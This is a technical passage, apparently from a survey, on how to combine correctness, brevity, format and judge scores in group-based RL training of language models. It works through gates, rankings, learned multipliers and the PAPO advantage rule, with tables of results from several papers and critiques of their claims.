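Zhi and colleagues use both readings of spread. They give a score less weight when its values are widely spread, but give more weight to kinds of prompt on which the answers' scores differ widely.

None of the schemes measures noise directly, and the spread of scores alone can't separate noise from consistent differences between answers. Suppose a judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.01. Early in training, consistent differences between answers might have a standard deviation of 0.05, so they account for 96% of the variance in the judge's scores. Later, when the answers have become more alike and that standard deviation has fallen to 0.005, they account for only 20%. GDPO gives the judge the same total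 influence in both cases. DVAO and SAW reduce it in the second case, which is right for this noisy judge but would be wrong for an exact score with equally small differences.

Whether a small spread in scores is worth enlarging therefore depends on the grader. When a program finds one right answer among sixteen, the spread is small, but the difference is real and the policy needs to learn from it. When a judge gives sixteen answers almost the same grade, most of the difference may be chance. Developers who have the judge grade each answer twice could shrink its normalised score more when the two sets of grades agree less.

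An exact score can still be unimportant. In the example with one overlong answer, the length count had no noise, but normalising it ranked a right answer below eight wrong ones.

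## Rules that put correctness first

Normalising each score separately evens out the scores' influence, but most developers want correctness to take precedence. They can build that priority into the reward, a ranking of the answers, the objective of the whole run, or the advantages.

### Paying extras only to right answers

A gate is the simplest of these rules. In the running example, it turns the reward into

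reward = correct × (1 + 0.2 × format + 0.3 × brevity + 0.6 × judge)

| Answer | Plain sum | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1.44 | +1.70 | 1.44 | +1.27 |
| B (right) | 1.06 | −0.55 | 1.06 | +0.68 |
| C (wrong) | 1.01 | −0.84 | 0 | −0.98 |
| D (wrong) | 1.10 | −0.31 | 0 | −0.98 |

Training now makes both right answers more likely and both wrong ones less likely. If the checker is binary and the bonuses are never negative, a right answer gets a reward of at least 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, so no choice of weights can rank a wrong answer above a right one.

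Even with the gate, a right answer can get a negative advantage. In the earlier group of six brief right answers, one long right answer and one wrong answer, the gate lowers the mean reward from 1.1375 to 1.1. The long right answer earns 1.0, which is still below the mean, so the update pushes against it.

If the checker gives partial credit, the gate needs a threshold. An answer below the threshold can't outscore one that meets it, but the bonus can still reverse the order of two answers that both meet it. Suppose a program must pass at least half its tests to qualify for a bonus of up to 0.3. A program that passes 50% and gets the full bonus scores 0.8, while one that passes 70% and gets no bonus scores 0.7.

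Policies can also be inverted under a gate. With a gated brevity bonus of 0.3, and right answers as brief as the policy's average answer, the careful and quick policies earn

careful: 0.90 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.954

quick: 0.80 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 1.016

The quick policy still wins, but it needs an accuracy of at least 0.75 to do so, compared with 0.69 under the plain sum.

The gate does limit how much accuracy the model can lose. Let p* be the best accuracy the model could reach and W the largest possible bonus. The most accurate policy earns at least p*, and a policy with accuracy p earns at most p × (1 + W). So the policy with the highest reward must have an accuracy of at least p*/(1 + W), which is 77% of the best accuracy when W is 0.3. The plain sum guarantees only p* − W. With the same W, on problems where the best possible accuracy is 20%, the gate guarantees 15%, while under the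 plain sum the optimal policy may give up on them.

### What a gate costs

When every answer in a group is wrong, the gate gives them all zero reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. This prevents a judge's scores from influencing the update, but it also means that partial progress earns no reward. The gate has no effect when every answer is right, so the auxiliary scores still determine the whole update.

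*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes an extreme version. Its reward is the minimum of three binary scores, for format, length and diversity, so a response earns 1 if it passes all three checks and 0 otherwise. Passing one check can't make up for failing another, but a response that fails one check gets the same 0 as one that fails all three.

A driving experiment suggests how much the lost signal can matter. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path. The benchmark's score is a product, so one collision or one departure from the drivable area reduces it to zero for that scene. These are the results on real scenes:

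| Training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 0.651 |
| GRPO on an equally weighted sum | 0.445 |
| GRPO on the product | 0.612 |
| GRPO with learned weights (described below) | 0.774 |

The product did much better than the sum, but it left the model worse than before on the very measure used as its reward.

Gates work well even when the checker makes random errors. The earlier checker passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. With that checker, the plain sum gives a wrong answer a higher average reward than a right one if the wrong answer's auxiliary reward is more than 0.7 higher. Under the gate, a right answer with no bonus averages 0.9, while a wrong answer with the full bonus of 1.1 averages only 0.2 × 2.1 = 0.42.

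The gate doesn't help with wrong answers that the checker always accepts, since they get every bonus too. It also increases the reward lost to a false rejection. If the checker rejected answer A for writing 0.5 instead of 1/2, A's reward would be 0, compared with 0.44 under the plain sum.

### Ranking by correctness, then length

Instead of adding scores, developers can sort the answers. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, place right answers above wrong ones, then sort the right ones by length in steps of 2,048 tokens. A reward model breaks the remaining ties and ranks the wrong answers among themselves. An answer with rank r out of r_max earns

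reward = correct + 0.1 × tanh(r_max/r − 1)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, so the bonus stays between 0 and 0.1 and every right answer outscores every wrong one. But the curve levels off quickly, so the formula barely separates the best answers from each other. In a group of eight, first place gets a bonus of 0.1000, second place 0.0995 and last place 0.

Niu and colleagues also limit the advantages, so that a right answer's can't go below −0.001 and a wrong answer's can't go above +0.001. This almost eliminates wrong signs, including in tied groups. If all the answers are wrong, the reward model still ranks them, but the update can do little except discourage the lowest-ranked ones.

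Ranking discards the size of score differences, which prevents a judge with widely varying scores from dominating the reward. But it also turns a 0.02 difference between two answers into a full step in rank, even if the judge would reverse their order when scoring them again.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 55.4% accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.4% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9%, compared with 62.9%. Both models also wrote shorter answers than their GRPO counterparts. The method adds a reward model as well as a ranking, so the gains don't measure the effect of the priority rule alone.

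In an ablation on the smaller model, leaving correctness out of the sorting lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 45.7%. Leaving out length changed accuracy by only 0.1 points and increased the average answer from 6,013 to 6,317 tokens, so the length rule shortened answers by only about 5%.

### Ranking without priorities

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, avoid weights altogether. Their method, POLPO, ranks one answer above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. Suppose three programs have these results on three tests:

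| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | pass | pass | fail |
| Second | fail | fail | pass |
| Third | pass | fail | fail |

The first program beats the third, and the second is not comparable with either. Each program gets a score s, which measures how much more probable it is under the current policy than under a reference policy. Training then maximises the total probability of all complete rankings that respect the known comparisons. Here the second program cancels out, leaving

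probability = e^(s₁) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₃))

A small experiment shows a limitation of summed rewards. A policy had to assemble a program that replaces multiples of two given numbers with words, and each program was tested on 60 inputs. POLPO reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples. Training with a reward for passing all the tests did not reach 90% within 512,000 samples.

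Rewarding the share of tests passed worked only in some runs. With 3 and 11 as the two numbers, this reward produced programs that passed 98% of tests on average after 153,600 samples, but their chance of handling the input 33, a multiple of both, was 0.03%.

The gains on ordinary programming problems were smaller. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 44.7% with POLPO, compared with 41.5% when GRPO rewarded only complete success and 42.5% when it rewarded the share of tests passed. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.9%, 66.5% and 66.6%. All figures are averages over three training runs.

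POLPO suits tasks where every check matters equally, but it doesn't put correctness first. Under its comparison rule, A beats B and D beats C in the running example, but no right answer is comparable with any wrong one. The update would therefore favour D over C, though both are wrong, and the difference between right and wrong would not affect it.

Something similar may have happened on MathIF, which combines mathematics problems with instructions about the form of the answer. Without extended reasoning, the POLPO model followed all the instructions 81.4% of the time and solved 26.9% of the problems, while GRPO with a reward for complete success followed them all 55.7% of the time and solved 31.4%. POLPO did both slightly more often (21.4% against 20.2%). With extended reasoning, POLPO scored higher on every measure.

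### A lexicographic reward that isn't

*EvoIdeator* (2026) calls its reward lexicographic, but the reward doesn't always put primary items first. The paper trains a 4-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, and an LLM judge marks each proposal on nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, such as writing and length. The reward is the number of primary items met if that number is at least four, and otherwise the number of all items met. A proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore scores 7, while one that meets all five primary items scores 5.

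| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |

An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones outscores an idea that meets all nine. If the first idea were improved to meet a fourth primary item, its reward would fall from 7 to 4. The paper describes this formula as a strict priority for scientific rigour, but near the top of the scale it can give a more rigorous idea a lower reward.

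The trained model still improved. After one round of feedback, its ideas met an average of 3.2 primary items, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. The flaw matters only when an idea is about to meet a fourth primary item. First drafts met about 1.5, but by the second draft the average idea was close to the point where the reward falls. A plain weighted sum with five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would have enforced the intended order.

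### Constraints with learned weights

Developers can also fix the result they want and let the training run find the weight. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this with two learned models, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harmfulness, called the cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarises the problem as maximising the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold d. The method combines the two in one objective:

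average of [reward − λ × (cost − d)]

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the *multiplier* λ, which rises when the average cost is above d and falls when it is below. This differs from a weighted sum because the multiplier is learned. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with λ fixed, the policy maximises reward − λ × cost.

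The same method can protect accuracy. Suppose a developer wants the briefest answers possible with an accuracy of at least 0.85, so the policy maximises brevity + λ × accuracy:

careful: 0.2 + 0.90λ

quick: 0.9 + 0.80λ

When λ is below 7, the quick policy earns more but misses the target, so λ rises. Once λ passes 7, the careful policy earns more and exceeds the target, so λ falls again. An even mixture of the two would match the target exactly, with a brevity of 0.55, but training may keep switching between them. The average over the run can then match the target even if the final checkpoint doesn't.

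Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that some constrained problems have this difficulty whatever the weights. Their method gives the policy the current multipliers as an extra input and keeps updating the multipliers while the policy acts. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead changes the updates so that, under the conditions of its proof, the final policy converges.

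A constraint on the average also permits bad individual answers. If 95% of answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which meets a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors to Safe RLHF that address this. One requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

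Constraints can also limit a judge's influence. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. Developers first train a policy on the reward alone and note the reward level beyond which independent evaluations stop improving. They then train a new policy to reach that level while staying close to the original model. If the reward is a judge's score, the new policy gains nothing by raising the score past that level.

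### Learned weights in GRPO

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effect of the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues show that when the scores are added before this division, each multiplier is effectively scaled by the ratio of its score's spread to the total's spread. Raising one multiplier changes the total's spread, and so changes the effective weight of every other score. In their driving runs, the multiplier for staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model never reached the target.

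They therefore normalise each score before applying the multipliers. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) uses the same combination for models that reason about images. On GSM8K, Girgis and colleagues made brevity the objective and treated correctness, format and the validity of the final integer as constraints:

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 |
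| Learned multipliers, total normalised | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 |
| Learned multipliers, each score normalised | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 |
| PPO with learned multipliers | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 |

At 7 billion parameters, accuracy was 12 points higher with the constraint than with GDPO, but answers were twice as long. This is a more sensible trade-off, though not an improvement on both scores. The comparison includes no run trained on correctness alone, so it doesn't show how much the brevity objective still lowered accuracy.

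Training toward a compliance target doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it on new cases. The driving runs aimed for 99% compliance with each safety rule, but on the real test scenes compliance was 95.7% for avoiding collisions and 92.8% for staying in the drivable area. In groups where all responses are equally correct, correctness still adds nothing to the advantages, however large λ becomes.

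### A penalty that guarantees the sign

A creative-writing study from the AAAI conference in 2026 computes a new penalty for every group. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, score stories and slogans with a reward model for writing quality, while a language model checks whether each text obeys the user's constraints, such as a word limit. A text that breaks any constraint loses δ points, where

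δ = (n × best violator's score + n × γ − sum of all scores) ÷ (n − k)

Here n is the size of the group, k is the number of violators and γ is how far below the mean the best violator should end up. In the study's example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a constraint, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) ÷ 2 = 4, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5.

The violator now has a negative advantage, as intended. But it still ranks above the third text, which obeyed every constraint, and the update pushes against that text twice as hard. The rule guarantees that a violator's advantage is negative, but not that it is lower than the advantage of a text that obeyed every constraint. The rule is also undefined when every text breaks a constraint, because n − k is then zero. Liao and colleagues discard such groups.

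They compared the rule with simpler rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench measures writing quality, and the other two benchmarks measure how well the model follows instructions:

| Training | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Equally weighted sum | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
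| Penalty, without the group filter | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| Penalty, with the group filter | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The penalty beat the sum on all three benchmarks, but most of the gain in writing quality appeared only when the filter was added. The filter also removes groups whose scores are all very high or all very low, so it changes more than how violators are treated. Results were similar for three other models, except that one model's ComplexBench score fell from 53.9% to 52.4%. Human reviewers preferred the new method to the sum in 33.5% of direct comparisons, some of which were ties. The 72.75% win rate in the abstract matches neither win rate in the body of the study.

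### PAPO's rule and its proof

Yuan and colleagues apply the priority to the advantages. Their method, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO), first normalises the primary and auxiliary scores separately. If the two advantages have the same sign, or one is zero, it adds them in the usual way, as A_primary + α × A_auxiliary. If they have opposite signs, it shrinks the primary advantage:

A = A_primary × [1 − tanh(α × |A_auxiliary| ÷ (|A_primary| + ε))]

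For any finite non-negative number, tanh is at least 0 and less than 1, so the factor in brackets is always positive. A conflicting auxiliary score can therefore shrink the primary advantage almost to zero but can't reverse its sign, and all answers with a positive primary advantage stay above all answers with a negative one. The last step subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which preserves the order.

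In the running example, if we combine the weighted auxiliary scores into one and set α = 1, the advantages of A to D become +1.52, +0.26, −1.03 and −0.74, so both right answers gain probability.

The last step can still change signs. Take a group of four in which the only right answer is too long, and one of the three wrong answers is within the length limit:

| Answer | Correctness | Length | After PAPO's rule | Final advantage |
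|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, too long | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.18 | +1.51 |
| Wrong, within the limit | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.003 | +0.29 |
| Wrong, too long (two answers) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.15 | −0.90 |

The answers are ranked correctly, but the update makes a wrong answer more likely. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can change sign in this way, and attribute it to the shift of the common reference point, not to the auxiliary score overriding the primary one. Yet this answer's advantage would be −0.58 with correctness alone, so the length score caused the change.

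The proof also excludes primary advantages of zero, which occur in tied groups, where the answers are all correct or all wrong. For these groups, PAPO returns α × A_auxiliary, and the final normalisation cancels α. The earlier group of four wrong answers with nearly equal judge scores therefore gets the same advantages as under plain GRPO, as large as ±1.41. With four answers per prompt, as in the mathematics runs, about two thirds of groups are tied when accuracy is 90%. Yuan and colleagues filtered out groups without effective variation in reward, but this would remove tied groups only if the filter measured variation in correctness alone.

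In PPO, the rule's output can also jump at individual tokens when the primary advantage is near zero. With α = 1 and an auxiliary advantage of −2, a token with a primary advantage of +0.001 gets a combined advantage of almost 0, while a token at −0.001 gets −2.001. A tiny error in the value model can therefore determine whether the auxiliary score counts in full or hardly at all.

### PAPO's results

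The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems, with an auxiliary reward for answers of at most 8,000 tokens. Yuan and colleagues tested each model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and again with random sampling. Each figure averages six benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy, greedy | Within limit, greedy | Accuracy, sampled | Within limit, sampled |
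|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| PPO on the sum | 43.6% | 76.9% | 50.1% | 95.1% |
| PPO with PAPO | 56.6% | 80.3% | 59.1% | 83.4% |
| GRPO on the sum | 51.0% | 81.2% | 52.5% | 96.9% |
| GRPO with PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 89.9% |

With greedy decoding, PPO on the plain sum lost 9.8 points of accuracy while many more answers met the length limit. PAPO improved both measures. With sampling, PAPO was still 7 to 9 points more accurate than the plain sum, but it kept fewer answers within the limit. Whether PAPO is also better on length therefore depends on the decoding method.

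Most of the drop in PPO's average score comes from two small benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each and together make up a third of the average. PPO's correct answers fell from 17 to 7 on AIME 2024 and from 12 to 7 on AIME 2025, and these 15 problems account for about 86% of the drop.

Another table in the paper shows a much smaller drop in PPO's accuracy, from 57.6% to 54.5%, probably because it pools all the problems, so the AIME sets make up under 5% of the total. Pooling the published scores gives 57.4% and 54.5%, if Minerva has 48 problems. The paper lists 272, but the Minerva scores are multiples of 1/48. In the same table, a value model with separate outputs for correctness and length raises PPO's accuracy to 55.7%, and adding PAPO's rule raises it to 61.1%, so most of the improvement comes from the rule.

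The plain sum can raise accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PPO on the sum raised overall accuracy from 39.4% to 45.8%, and PAPO raised it to 48.1%. On tool use, PAPO with GRPO reached 89.9% and the sum reached 87.7%, both with an average of 0.33 tool calls. Yuan and colleagues also made safety the primary score for models that answer questions about images. Their charts show answers that were safer than those from *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which uses learned multipliers, and similarly helpful.

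Yuan and colleagues argue that PAPO keeps useful information that a gate would discard, but their mathematics experiments don't test this. They label GDPO a gating method, yet the version they trained has no gate. The main comparison also lacks a run trained on correctness alone, so it doesn't show how much accuracy PAPO still loses.

### Guarantees about answers, updates and policies

The rules protect different things:

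| Rule | Does every right answer outrank every wrong one in its group? | Can an advantage have the wrong sign? | What follows for the final policy's accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate (binary checker, no negative bonuses) | yes | only for right answers | the reward's optimum keeps at least 1/(1 + W) of the best accuracy |
| Correctness-first ranking with limited advantages | yes | by at most 0.001 | no bound |
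| Pareto ranking | no | yes | no bound |
| Learned multipliers | no | yes | meets the target on average, if training converges and the target is reachable |
| Group penalty, with correctness as the constraint | no | only for right answers | no bound |
| PAPO | yes, if the group is not tied | yes | no bound |

Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one within each group doesn't prevent the switch from the careful policy to the quick one, because all of these rules can still favour short correct answers over long correct ones. The ranking doesn't reflect the resulting loss of accuracy, because it compares answers only with others from the same policy.

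A developer who can specify an acceptable accuracy can use a learned multiplier to keep average accuracy at that level, and can add a gate so that wrong answers earn no bonuses. The target should apply separately to hard problems, since an overall average can hide a drop in accuracy on them.
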